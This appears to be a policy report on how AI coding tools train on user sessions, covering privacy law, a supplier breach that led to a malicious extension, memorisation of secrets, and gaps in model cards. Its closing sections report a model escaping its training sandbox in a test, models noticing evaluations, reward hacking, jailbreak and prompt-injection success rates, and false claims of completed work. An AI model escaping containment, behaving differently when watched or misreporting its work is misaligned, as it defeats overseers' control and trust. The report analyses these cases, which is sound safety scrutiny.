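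GitHub also promises not to train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the copies it stores. It can still train on code that Copilot reads from them during a session. Autocomplete might read a few lines around the cursor. An agent may open dozens of files to fix one bug, so the promise protects much less of the repository when the user runs one.

JetBrains has the clearest time limit, but it says people with non-commercial licences must opt out again on every new machine because the setting isn't linked to their accounts. In *Better AI Depends on Better Data* (2025), JetBrains said it would make sure "no sensitive or personal information is shared". It acknowledges in its *Product Data Collection and Usage Notice* (2026) that the data may contain personal and business information. The later wording is more believable because full prompts and source code will sometimes contain both.

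Only SpaceX offered to delete data it had already collected. Willison (2026) quotes its statement that it was doing so and had stopped retaining Grok Build data by default. By 28 July, its documentation described a consent screen for retention (Tech Dev Notes, *xAI Docs*, 2026). Grok Build now has the most protective default in the table, but SpaceX made these changes only after users objected to the uploads.

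### A client's code on a personal account

Suppose a programmer works for an agency that builds online shops. He opens one of its repositories in Cursor on his own individual plan, with privacy mode off, and asks the agent to fix a tax bug. The repository contains a client's checkout code, which is covered by a confidentiality agreement. A test file contains a real shopper's name and address, copied from a live order. The agent reads the file while looking for the bug, and both the client's code and the shopper's details enter the session trace.

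The programmer agreed to Cursor's terms and allowed training, but his employer did not. Even if the agency has a Cursor team account with privacy mode enforced, that setting doesn't cover his personal account. Cursor's data processing agreement limits what the company may do with a business customer's personal data, but it doesn't cover individual plans. The client has no contract with Cursor. The shopper gave her address to receive a parcel. She has probably never heard of Cursor and has no account in which to change a setting.

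Since June 2025, Cursor's terms have made programmers responsible for keeping personal data out of their prompts (Schneider, 2025, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*). That rule makes some sense when a person types or pastes every word, but here the agent chose the file, and the programmer may not have known that the address was in it. GitHub likewise holds users responsible for having the right to post content they didn't create. Such clauses determine who is liable if the client complains, but they don't give the client or the shopper a say.

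A better solution is to attach the restriction to the code instead of the account. GitHub does this in part by excluding data from enterprise-owned repositories, even when the person working on them has an individual plan. JetBrains is considering per-project settings. A company could also let owners mark a repository as off-limits for session collection by any coding tool. That would protect the client's code, but the shopper would still depend on someone else to notice her address.

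Employers can also set rules. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using personal Copilot plans on the university's code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval. But the university will struggle to check which account someone uses at home.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Consent is one basis, but it requires a clear act by the person, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box doesn't count. So a company that trains by default needs another basis. GitHub, JetBrains (for non-commercial users) and Cognition (in its *Privacy Policy*) rely on "legitimate interests", which lets a company use personal data without consent if it passes a test.

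The European Data Protection Board, which represents the national authorities, explained in Opinion 28/2024 how the test applies to AI models. The company must first identify a lawful, specific and real interest. It must then show that it needs the personal data to pursue that interest and that no less intrusive method would do. Finally, it must weigh its interest against the rights and reasonable expectations of the people concerned. Safeguards such as removing identifying details or offering an unconditional opt-out before training begins can tip the balance in the company's favour.

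Building a better coding tool is plainly a legitimate interest, but whether training on users' sessions is necessary for it is more open to dispute. GitHub reports that adding sessions from Microsoft employees improved acceptance rates in several programming languages, and JetBrains had promising results with data from its own staff. A regulator could ask why these companies also need data from the public. Their best answer is that employees of large software companies work on a narrow range of projects, so a model trained only on their sessions would work less well for other people.

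In the last step, the programmer and the shopper are in very different positions. A Copilot user who received GitHub's notice and can switch training off can reasonably expect their sessions to be used for it. The shopper can't expect it or object in time, so the company has to rely on filters to remove her details before training. GitHub says it has such filters. Cursor's missed some credentials, and names and addresses are harder to recognise than access keys because they have no fixed format. In May 2025, a court in Cologne allowed Meta to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts on the basis of legitimate interests, but that ruling is a weak precedent for training on private repositories.

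Europeans can object to any processing based on legitimate interests, so free Devin users in the EU can object to training even though the product's settings don't give them that option. Cognition could still refuse if it showed compelling grounds that outweigh theirs. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new GDPR article that would confirm legitimate interests as a possible basis for developing AI, subject to safeguards that include an unconditional right to object. This would make training by default legally safer, but it would also make it hard for Cognition to keep denying free users in Europe an opt-out. Both rights cover only personal data, so they don't apply to code that identifies nobody.

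The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024 its staff warned that a company may break the law if it starts using customers' data for AI training and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. The FTC applied this principle as early as 2004, when it took action against Gateway Learning, a seller of reading courses. The company had promised not to rent out customers' personal information, then revised its policy and rented out information collected under the old promise.

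GitHub's change fits this principle fairly well, since it gave notice and set a starting date. Cognition's change is more open to challenge. Its current page says that it "may use your data" for training and doesn't distinguish sessions recorded before July 2026, when Cognition still promised to ask first. If Cognition trained on those older sessions without asking, its conduct would resemble Gateway Learning's. Nothing in its policy shows that it has done so, and Cognition could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that limits the new default to new sessions.

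A typical confidentiality agreement also protects the agency's client by forbidding the agency to disclose the client's code or use it for other purposes. The programmer can't release the agency from that promise by accepting Cursor's terms. The agency may have broken the agreement as soon as the code reached Cursor, whether or not Cursor trained on it. The client can sue the agency, but it has no contractual claim against Cursor. If the client tolerates such use, it might also weaken its own legal position, because trade-secret law in the US and the EU protects only information whose owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

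### What a deleted trace leaves in the model

If the client finds out and Cursor deletes the trace, no one can copy it later or use it in future training. Deletion doesn't change a model already trained on the trace, because that training altered the model's parameters, each of which also reflects a vast number of other examples.

Nor can the company simply subtract the trace's contribution. A training step has the form

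θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηgₜ(θₜ)

where θₜ stands for the parameters before step t, η is the size of the step, and gₜ is the direction in which that step's data push the parameters. If the trace added u to the direction at step k, then leaving it out would have changed the parameters by −ηu. But the next step would have started from a different place and pushed in a slightly different direction. After that step, the difference is approximately

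−η(I + ηG)u

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves u unchanged, and G contains the rates at which the next direction changes with the parameters. Every later step multiplies the difference by another such matrix, so after thousands of steps it may look nothing like the original u.

The reliable way to remove a trace's influence from a trained model is to return to a checkpoint from before the trace was used and train again without it, which is expensive for a large model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) splitting the data among several separately trained models, so that a deletion requires retraining only one. Coding companies want a single strong model, which this design doesn't produce.

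Real-time reinforcement learning also makes it harder to undo the effect of a user's session. Once the session has helped train a checkpoint, other users' reactions to that checkpoint help train the next one. Removing the session from the logs and retraining on the rest wouldn't recreate a model that had never learned from it, because the later sessions might have gone differently too.

One trace among billions of tokens usually has a tiny influence on a model. The danger is that the model memorises details, such as a password that appears in many sessions. Under Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant, so a right to erasure could in some cases apply to the model itself. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

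Companies sometimes use this technical limit to excuse more than it covers. Lovable, which makes a tool for building applications, warns that an opt-out doesn't retract content from models it has already trained or datasets it has already assembled. Removing content from a trained model is difficult, but leaving it in a dataset is mostly a choice, since a company can delete a user's records before training if it can still identify them. JetBrains keeps no identifiers that link its data to an account, which protects users' privacy but probably makes it harder to find and remove one person's sessions.

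### Do users choose, or do defaults choose for them?

The companies argue that they can't build good tools from public code alone. JetBrains says that models do well on simple tasks but worse on professional developers' complicated projects, which public datasets rarely capture. An opt-in also yields a skewed sample. Zed, another code editor, stores a conversation only if the user rates an answer. This rule is clear, but people who rate answers may differ from other users, and a model trained on their sessions could learn their preferences.

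Some evidence suggests that the controls work. Cursor reported that none of the traces stolen from it in 2026 came from privacy mode. Its servers also treat a request as private if the label showing the user's setting is missing, according to a company statement quoted in *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*, a thread on Cursor's forum. If a software fault drops the label, Cursor loses some training data, but the fault doesn't expose a user who had refused.

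Critics reply that a working switch doesn't help people who never touch it. Research on pensions supports them. Madrian and Shea (2001) found that far more new employees at an American company joined its pension plan once the company enrolled them automatically, although they could leave at any time. Programmers may pay more attention to their software settings than employees do to their pensions, but the default probably still has some effect.

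The companies in the table publish almost nothing that shows how large the effect is. The same forum thread quotes Cursor as saying that more than 50% of its users have privacy mode enabled. Team accounts start with it on, so fewer than half of users may have chosen it themselves. If 40% of users were on such teams and all left it on, the total would reach 50% if only about 17% of the other users (10 of every 60) had enabled it. If 10% were on teams, about 44% of the others (40 of every 90) would need to have enabled it. Cursor could resolve this uncertainty by publishing the share for each plan.

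The argument that free users provide their data in exchange for the product has some merit. JetBrains gives non-commercial users its editors for free, and it has offered free subscriptions to a few companies willing to share their data, which suggests that it considers the data valuable. But a company can offer a free plan without requiring users to let it train on their data. GitHub and Lovable let free users opt out without losing any features. Cognition may have less money than GitHub to subsidise free accounts, but it could at least let free users keep their data private in exchange for a lower usage limit.

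Companies could also ask every new user for permission to train on their sessions, with neither answer preselected. They would probably get fewer sessions than if training were on by default, but perhaps still enough to improve their models. Tencent's completion model improved markedly after training on sessions from far fewer people than use the larger coding products.

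## What happens to sessions once they are stored?

Once a user has allowed training, the company may keep her sessions for months and share them with suppliers. If the company is sold, its new owner may take control of them. In October 2026 an attacker copied some of Cursor's stored sessions and used passwords and keys found in them to break into other systems.

### From a training archive to a malicious extension

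Cursor had given Fireworks, its training supplier, a read-only access key to an online storage folder it used to share data. In its account of 13 November, Cursor wrote that Fireworks had exposed this key and that an attacker had used it to copy coding-agent traces, mostly from 2025. All the traces came from sessions outside privacy mode, which Cursor had permission to use for training.

A few of the sessions still contained working credentials, which the attacker used to get into Cursor's online business tools. These credentials most likely came from sessions of Cursor's own staff, who also use the product, though Cursor doesn't identify the sessions. In the tools, the attacker found archived source code, customer-support emails, contact details and summaries of some agent conversations. The tools also held more credentials, including some that users had sent to Cursor's support team.

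On 29 October the attacker used one of the newly stolen credentials to place malicious copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in Cursor's marketplace for extensions (add-on programs for the editor). The copies tried to install a backdoor for remote access, according to *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). According to Cursor's first notice, they were online for just over 11 hours, from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time. Up to 5,000 users may have received one. The attacker altered only the copies that Cursor caches for quick delivery, so the original extension in the public registry Open VSX was still clean. Cursor warned that uninstalling the extension might not remove the threat.

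Cursor said that the copied traces belonged to fewer than 0.05% of users outside privacy mode, and that less than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. These percentages exclude the clients and shoppers whose code or details may appear in the traces. The malicious extension probably threatened more people than the stolen traces did, since Cursor would need 10 million users outside privacy mode for 0.05% of them to reach 5,000. Privacy mode didn't protect users from the extension, because it doesn't control which programs they install.

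### Fireworks' version

Fireworks describes two intrusions. On 6 October it discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the intruder had reached keys and tokens that customers stored for running evaluations. Fireworks initially said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' datasets, but on 9 November it acknowledged that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026).

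The second intrusion began at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes Fireworks as saying that on 24 October the intruder reached its development machines and ran an unauthorised program, which affected more customer data. Cursor's account doesn't specify which intrusion exposed its key. Uber and the workplace software company Notion also traced data breaches to Fireworks, but David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three.

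Fireworks also said that its service for running models keeps no customer data by default, and that it had no evidence of leaked prompts or answers (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). This is consistent with Cursor's statement that the attacker did not reach live requests. But Fireworks' default does not protect an archive that a customer deliberately stores and shares.

### What keeping the traces made possible

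Some weaknesses in this chain were unrelated to training. Cursor's business tools held customers' credentials, and a stolen credential was enough to change what the marketplace delivered. An attacker entering those tools by another route could have planted the same extension. Suppliers can also leak other kinds of data. Uber reported that an attacker used its supplier's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data.

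If Cursor hadn't kept the traces and shared them with Fireworks, the attacker couldn't have used the exposed key to copy them and get the credentials that opened the first business tool. Cursor says it stored the traces for "historical offline analysis". Real-time reinforcement learning needs sessions with the current version of a model, so by October 2026 traces from 2025 were useless for that, though they could still serve as text for mid-training or as material for tests. If Cursor had deleted traces after 90 days, every trace from 2025 would have been gone by the end of March 2026. A one-year limit like JetBrains' would have removed only the older traces from 2025.

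Better filtering would also have helped, but a filter has to be nearly perfect to stop this kind of attack. Scanners search for known formats, such as the fixed prefix that many services put at the start of a key, and for strings that look random. A password made of ordinary words fits neither description. If a scanner catches each credential independently with probability c, the probability that at least one of N credentials gets through is

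1 − cᴺ

If a scanner catches 99.9% of the credentials in an archive that contains 10,000, it misses about ten on average, and the chance that it misses at least one is over 99.99%. An attacker may need only one that still works. Deleting old sessions reduces the number of credentials in the archive, and replacing keys regularly makes the missed ones useless.

Since the attack, Cursor has cut off Fireworks' access to shared data, expanded its scanning for secrets, and restricted more of its credentials to the networks where they belong. The network restriction would stop a thief who uses a key from elsewhere, but might not stop one who is already inside the supplier's network. Cursor has not announced a limit on how long it keeps traces, although such a limit would reduce the damage from any future theft.

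### Grok Build and the promise to delete

In Cursor's case, the users had at least allowed training. In July 2026, SpaceX's Grok Build command-line tool uploaded entire repositories even from users who had opted out. A repository's history may still contain a password long after a programmer deleted it from the current code.

Elon Musk promised that SpaceX would delete the uploaded data. Deletion was the right remedy, but users can't verify it. SpaceX would have to find and delete the original files, their backups, and any datasets derived from them. An independent auditor could check whether it had done so.

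Deletion also protects data only if it happens before a theft. On 4 November, Notion deleted everything it held at Fireworks as a precaution, according to its *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). Two days later, Fireworks told Notion that attackers might already have accessed customer data.

### When the company changes hands

*Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* (The Information, October 2026) reported that Cursor's engineers discovered a potential problem in the weeks before the August launch of Grok Bot, SpaceX's personal AI agent. Cursor was developing Grok Bot while SpaceX was buying the company. Staff investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX, but that doesn't establish that it had.

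The timing matters because SpaceX didn't own Cursor until 14 August. Before then, giving SpaceX a customer's confidential data meant disclosing it to an outsider, which normally requires permission. Afterwards, Cursor would be sharing the data with its owner, which its privacy policy permits for personal data, even though the customer's reasons for wanting the data kept private haven't changed.

SpaceX bought the company that had made the contracts, so Cursor is still bound by them, including the promise not to train on sessions in privacy mode. But SpaceX can now decide what to do with sessions where the contracts leave a choice, and it may have stronger reasons to use that freedom. On the day the deal closed, Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*.

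When Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, the FTC's consumer-protection director warned both companies that WhatsApp had to keep its earlier privacy promises and would need users' clear consent to make materially different use of data it had already collected. In 2016 WhatsApp changed its policy to share account information with Facebook, and gave existing users 30 days to refuse the use of that information for advertising. The original promises still applied after the sale, but the company could revise them, and users who missed the notice lost their chance to object.

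Besides Cursor, another possible source of second-hand data for Grok is failed start-ups, whose customer records SpaceX has discussed buying, according to Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*. Constantin notes that in Europe a failed company cannot sell data it never had a right to. The same reasoning applies to companies that are still operating. If a user allowed Cursor to train only a coding agent, selling Cursor doesn't give the buyer permission to train a general model. To respect such limits, a company could store each trace with the version of the terms under which it collected the session. A new owner could then exclude the traces whose terms don't cover its plans, instead of applying today's policy to the whole archive.

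### How a model can leak its training data

Besides being stolen from storage, a session can leak through a model that has memorised it. A model has memorised a passage when it can reproduce the passage itself and not only the general patterns in it. Mid-training encourages this because it raises the probability of every token in the text, including the tokens of an access key. A model can predict much ordinary code from general patterns in the programming language. A random key follows no such pattern, so the model can improve its prediction only by storing something about that particular key.

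In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checking whether its most likely continuation matched the original exactly. By this test, GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Memorisation increased with model size, prompt length and the number of times a passage appeared in the data.

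*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. An agent may open the same configuration file in every session on a project, and each turn's input repeats the earlier ones, so an access key that appears once in the repository could appear hundreds of times in the training data. To remove these copies, the company would have to look for repeated passages within sessions, not just identical sessions, because the conversation around the file differs each time.

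Large models have plenty of room for such details. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. A random 40-character key drawn from 64 symbols contains 240 bits, about the capacity of 67 parameters. The researchers measured models much smaller than Kimi or Grok, so the figure may not carry over exactly, but a model with a trillion parameters clearly has room for a key.

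Coding tools have reproduced real secrets. For *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2024), Huang, Li and colleagues took public files that contained credentials, removed the credentials, and asked coding tools to complete the files. Two of the credentials they obtained were still valid. Those credentials were already in public files, but a model trained on private sessions could give an outsider a secret that had never been public.

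The risk also depends on how training uses a session. In real-time reinforcement learning, a Composer model learns to repeat or avoid its own actions. The customer's files are part of its context, but the reward doesn't directly train it to reproduce them. It could still learn a secret that it copied into a command, if that command earned a high reward. Mid-training on complete transcripts carries more risk because the model learns to predict the files too. The company can exclude the files, but then the model misses much of what it could learn from real software.

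A developer can measure memorisation before release by planting canaries, random strings that appear nowhere except in its training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues proposed a measure for this in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). If there are N possible strings and the model ranks the planted one r-th from most to least likely, the canary's exposure is

log₂ N − log₂ r

For a planted six-digit code, N is one million. The code's exposure is about 20 bits if the model ranks it first, but usually only a bit or two if the model has learned nothing about it, because its rank is then random. Cursor or SpaceX could plant some codes once and others a hundred times to estimate how often a real secret must appear before the model begins to leak it.

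### What "anonymized" can mean for code

In a footnote, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes the session data used for the model's supplementary training as "anonymized Cursor workflow data". The footnote doesn't define "anonymized", which could mean several levels of protection.

The simplest way to anonymize stored sessions is to remove the account name from each trace. Notion called most of the transcripts in its breach "unattributable" because they weren't labeled with an author or workspace. Yet it advised affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat. A key still opens an account after the user's name is removed from the transcript. Notion's transcripts also left out the results of tool calls. In a coding session, those results often contain the customer's files, so a coding trace without a name can reveal far more than Notion's transcripts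 did.

A company can also remove names, email addresses and credentials from the text. These can appear in many parts of source code, including comments, test data, folder names and web addresses. An internal project name may identify a company to anyone who knows its industry. Replacing every distinctive name with something like "Class17" would hide more, but it would also make the code much harder for both people and models to understand.

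Removing names from code doesn't always make it anonymous. In *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues (2015) matched programs from a coding contest to 1,600 programmers with 94% accuracy, using features such as the code's layout and structure. Their task was easier than identifying an unknown person from a work project, because they had labelled samples from every candidate. Code written largely by an agent probably also reveals less about the programmer's style.

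Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee, and it applies to the training itself. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let M be a randomised training procedure. For any set S of possible models, M must satisfy

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

If ε and δ are small, adding or removing one record can barely change the trained model. Developers usually achieve this by limiting each record's influence on a training step and adding random noise.

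Google trained its one-billion-parameter model VaultGemma (2025) this way, with ε of at most 2, and detected no memorisation in its tests. But the model performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The guarantee also covered only single sequences of 1,024 tokens, but a key repeated in a hundred sessions would appear in many of them. To protect such a key, a coding company would need to treat all of one customer's sessions as a single record, which requires more noise or far more customers.

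Anonymizing sessions also protects people but not business secrets. Suppose a retailer's checkout code contains an unusual method for detecting fraud, and a contractor opens it in a session that Cursor is allowed to train on. Cursor could remove every name and password and still teach the method to a model that the retailer's competitors use. The only reliable way to protect that code is to keep it out of the training data.

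## What safety documentation comes with the models?

Outsiders need test results to judge whether a model is safe to run on a customer's computer, even if other customers' names were removed from its training data. Developers usually publish these results in a system card or model card, a document that reports a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX formerly called xAI, has published cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6. The main document for most of Cursor's and Cognition's own models is a launch announcement.

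### What a full card contains

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is a convenient yardstick, because the company published it in April, before it had released a model trained with Cursor. It is only eight pages long, and nearly all of it is about safety.

The card first covers misuse. xAI gave Grok 4.20 several thousand harmful requests in six languages, then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In chat, the model complied with at most 2% of the requests, even with jailbreaks. It did much worse as an agent. It failed to refuse 30% of the tasks in AgentHarm, a set of explicitly malicious tasks such as fraud. On AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the agent reads), 33% of attacks succeeded.

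The next part covers alignment, meaning whether the model tends to behave badly. xAI tested whether the model lies under pressure, gives in to users' mistakes or overstates its confidence. xAI also used an automated tool to build detailed scenarios from handwritten outlines, for example to see whether the model would sabotage its operator. In 9% of these audits, the model remarked that it might be in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, and xAI acknowledges that the model might also notice without saying so.

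Finally, the card covers dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry, hacking and manipulation. xAI measured these without safeguards, since safeguards can fail, and described its refusal training and input filters separately. It gave human scores for comparison where possible. It also linked the tests to its safety framework, its published rules for severe risks, which xAI (2025) last updated on 30 December.

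Even in this card, xAI does not name the outside evaluators who received an early version of the model or publish their findings, and it describes the training data only in broad categories.

### The releases compared

The table covers the companies' own documents for each model. "Outside safety tests" excludes independent measurements of coding ability. Where an entry is "Not found", the company may still have documented the point elsewhere or shared it privately with customers.

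| Model | Safety tests | Safeguards | Training data | Outside safety tests | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (yardstick) | Misuse, prompt injection, alignment, biology, chemistry, hacking, manipulation | Refusal training, input filters | Broad categories | Yes; evaluators unnamed, findings unpublished | Named |
| SWE-1 | Not found | Not found | User interactions in the editor | Not found | Not found |
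| Composer 1 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Composer 2 | Not found; tests of ambiguous requests and unwanted edits | Not found | Base named; mostly code | Not found | Not found |
| Composer 2.5 | Examples of reward hacking | Not found | Base named; synthetic tasks | Not found | Not found |
| SWE-1.7 | Refusals; code security for different customers | Training to refuse | Base named; tested coding tasks | Not found | Not found |
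| SWE-2 | Not found; notes on behaviour | Not found | Base named; simulated environments | Not found | Not found |
| SWE-2 Flash | Hacking ability | Weights withheld from the public | Base named; broad categories | Not found | Not found |
| SWE-2.1 | Hacking ability; attempts to escape during training | Blocks on some dangerous uses | Base named; broad task areas | Not found | Not found |
| Grok 4.5 | Misuse, biology, chemistry, hacking, honesty | Refusal training, filters | Broad categories; Cursor data in a footnote | Not found | Not found |
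| Grok 4.6 | As Grok 4.5, plus code security | Refusal training, filters | More detail; Cursor data in a footnote | Hacking; radiological and nuclear refusals | Named |
| Grok 4.7 | Scores on hacking and biology misuse | "Entirely new safeguard stack" | New base; harder tasks | LatchBio benchmark; unclear who ran it | Not found |

Cursor and Cognition publish reward formulas, training curves and comparisons of base models, which many larger developers keep private. This material mostly helps other engineers train a model, and a customer deciding whether to give the model access to a company's systems learns little from it.

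The companies' announcements describe model behaviour mainly as a matter of product quality. Cursor's *Composer 2.5 is now live!* promises "better behavior" and a model that follows complex instructions more reliably and is more pleasant to work with. In its announcement of SWE-2, Cognition praises the model's resourcefulness "within the user's boundaries". When a connection to another service was unavailable, SWE-2 reconstructed the data it needed from Slack messages it already had permission to read. That was probably helpful, but a safety test would also cover the harder case, where the only other route to the data is one the user hasn't authorised.

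### A card written mainly about capabilities

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. The first version of the model's card is dated 14 July, so customers could use the model for six days before the card appeared. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a disclosure form for the EU, also gives 14 July as the date the company placed the model on the EU market, which may explain the card's timing.

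SpaceXAI writes that the "primary purpose of this model card is to detail the capabilities" of Grok 4.5. Accordingly, the card has 14 pages of results on coding, engineering, office work and similar tasks, followed by eight on safety. Those eight pages still contain far more safety information than any Composer announcement, covering hacking, biology, chemistry, jailbreaks, child safety, self-harm, political bias and honesty. The coding results also include a useful test of whether the agent claims to have done work it never did.

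The Grok 4.5 card, however, omits several of the April card's tests that matter most for an agent. It has no AgentHarm or AgentDojo results, no sabotage audit, and no measure of whether the model recognises tests. SpaceXAI measured general refusals with prompts typical of consumer chat, although it was then selling Grok 4.5 through Cursor, office software, its API and its own coding agent, and had not yet added it to the consumer apps. A separate suite tests harmful hacking requests, but for fraud or harassment carried out by an agent, the card gives only a chat refusal rate, and Grok 4.20 had shown that chat and agent results can differ widely.

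The card also leaves unclear which safeguards protect a Cursor user. SpaceXAI writes that its refusal results also apply to Grok Build, its command-line agent, and that the model "may be augmented" with filters for severe harms, but it doesn't say which products have those filters.

Readers also can't check the conclusion that the model's knowledge of dangerous biology is "sub-threshold", because the card doesn't give the threshold or name the framework that sets it. The card reports that the model scored 65.5% on a virology troubleshooting test but omits the human score of 22%, which the April card included for the same test.

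### What changed in six days

SpaceXAI revised the card on 20 July without listing the changes, so readers have to compare the two versions line by line. One change clearly made the card more accurate. In the original, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 0.0% on a hacking test because it had refused to take part, which made Grok 4.5 look far more capable. The revision used results that other developers had measured without safeguards, which SpaceXAI took from Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards. Opus rose to 78.1%, close to Grok's 80.4%.

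Another change makes the biology results harder to interpret. SpaceXAI originally reported running two multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology and chemistry knowledge with the model's safeguards on, but the revision states that the tests in that section ran without safeguards unless otherwise noted. The scores, 90.9% and 87.3%, did not change. One description may have been wrong, or the safeguards may have made no difference, but SpaceXAI doesn't explain this in the card. If the safeguards were on, the scores could understate what the model knows.

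The revision also seems to have introduced an error. It changed Grok 4.5's score on DeepSearchQA, a test of research with a search engine, from 85.3% to 38.4%, and Opus 4.8's from 84.8% to 40.7%. The new figures match the models' scores on RelBench, an unrelated test of predictions from databases, and SpaceXAI's next card lists Grok 4.5's score as 85.3% again. The mistake isn't about safety, but it suggests that nobody checked the revision carefully.

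### Where the documents mention Cursor's data

The Grok 4.5 card mentions Cursor's data only in the footnote about "anonymized" workflow data. Its main text describes the training data as public data, internally generated data and other data to which SpaceXAI had secured rights. Cursor measured the workflow data in trillions of tokens, but a reader couldn't tell that from the card alone.

The EU summary of 8 July doesn't mention Cursor. xAI lists only interactions with Grok as user data from its own services. Cursor was still a separate company, so its sessions might fall under the form's heading for private datasets from third parties, where xAI refers only to data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts". That would be a defensible way to fill in the form, but Cursor's users couldn't tell from the answer that it covers their sessions.

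The August update, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), does name the Cursor data. However, it says the data was used in the extra training that turned Grok 4.5 into Grok 4.6, while the July card says Grok 4.5 had already been trained on it. The update's section on user data still names only Grok. None of these documents gives the number of sessions, the dates they cover or the privacy settings under which Cursor collected them.

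### Grok 4.6 and 4.7

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is better in several respects. It is dated 12 August, the day of the model's release, names the safety framework, and sets most safety results beside those for Grok 4.5, so readers can see where the new model did worse. On StrongREJECT, a public set of jailbreak tests, Grok 4.6 complied with 3.9% of harmful requests, up from 1.5% for Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI revised the card on 17 August and listed the changes, which included corrected results for the hacking and self-harm tests, but it didn't give the old figures.

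SpaceXAI also gave outside evaluators a version of the model without restrictions. It writes that they confirmed its findings on the model's hacking ability, but it doesn't name them or quote their results. Scale AI tested whether the model refused requests about radiological and nuclear weapons. Other firms, including Cognition, ran many of the coding and office benchmarks, so the model's usefulness got more independent checking than its safety.

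The previous card's tests for political bias and false claims of completed work are missing. The agent tests and the alignment audit from April didn't return either. That audit would have been especially useful here, because SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.5 models wrote some of the training examples for Grok 4.6. Other models screened out problematic examples, but this doesn't replace testing the finished model, because screening can miss hidden traits. Such traits pass most easily between models that share a starting point, and Grok 4.6 is a further-trained version of Grok 4.5.

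Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September with a larger base model. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) contains two paragraphs on safety and does not link to a card. SpaceXAI calls Grok 4.7 the strongest model it has tested on refusals and resistance to jailbreaks, but gives no figures for either. It does give one score for hacking misuse and one for biosafety. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) repeats the claims about safeguards and attributes them to the company. An outside reporter could do little else, because SpaceXAI did not describe the new safeguards or the test conditions.

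### How Cognition handled stronger hacking skills

Cognition's SWE-2.1, released on 24 November, more than doubled SWE-2's score on a test of turning software flaws into attacks. Cognition responded with precautions during training and after release.

During training, the model attempts its tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to keep its actions from affecting anything else. Cognition first had people try to break out of the sandbox. It then added a test in which the model itself tried to escape, with an automatic alert to researchers if it succeeded. The model escaped four times, each time through a weakness the human testers had missed. Cognition says its researchers responded immediately.

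This finding was useful to publish and is the kind that belongs in a system card. The alarm evidently worked at least four times. It is less clear what the model could have reached after getting out, or whether it ever tried to escape unasked during ordinary tasks. An unprompted escape would reveal a dangerous tendency, in addition to the ability the model showed when asked to escape.

For the released model, Cognition added safeguards that "detect and prevent the most dangerous kinds of behavior". They target a narrow set of harmful activities so that most legitimate work can continue. Cognition doesn't name these activities in its description of the safeguards, or say how often the safeguards stop them. SpaceXAI publishes two figures for its hacking safeguards, the share of harmful requests that get through and the share of harmless ones refused. A customer needs both, because a safeguard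 that blocks everything lets no harmful requests through, and one that blocks nothing refuses no harmless ones.

Some defensive work, such as proving that a flaw is exploitable, requires skills that the safeguards restrict. Cognition is therefore adding SWE-2.1 Cyber, a separate edition with looser limits, to its product Devin Security. SpaceXAI similarly lets invited partners use Grok 4.7's attack skills for defensive research. Separate editions are a sensible compromise if the company checks who receives the looser one. In its announcement, Cognition doesn't explain how it decides which Devin Security customers qualify, or whether it monitors what they do.

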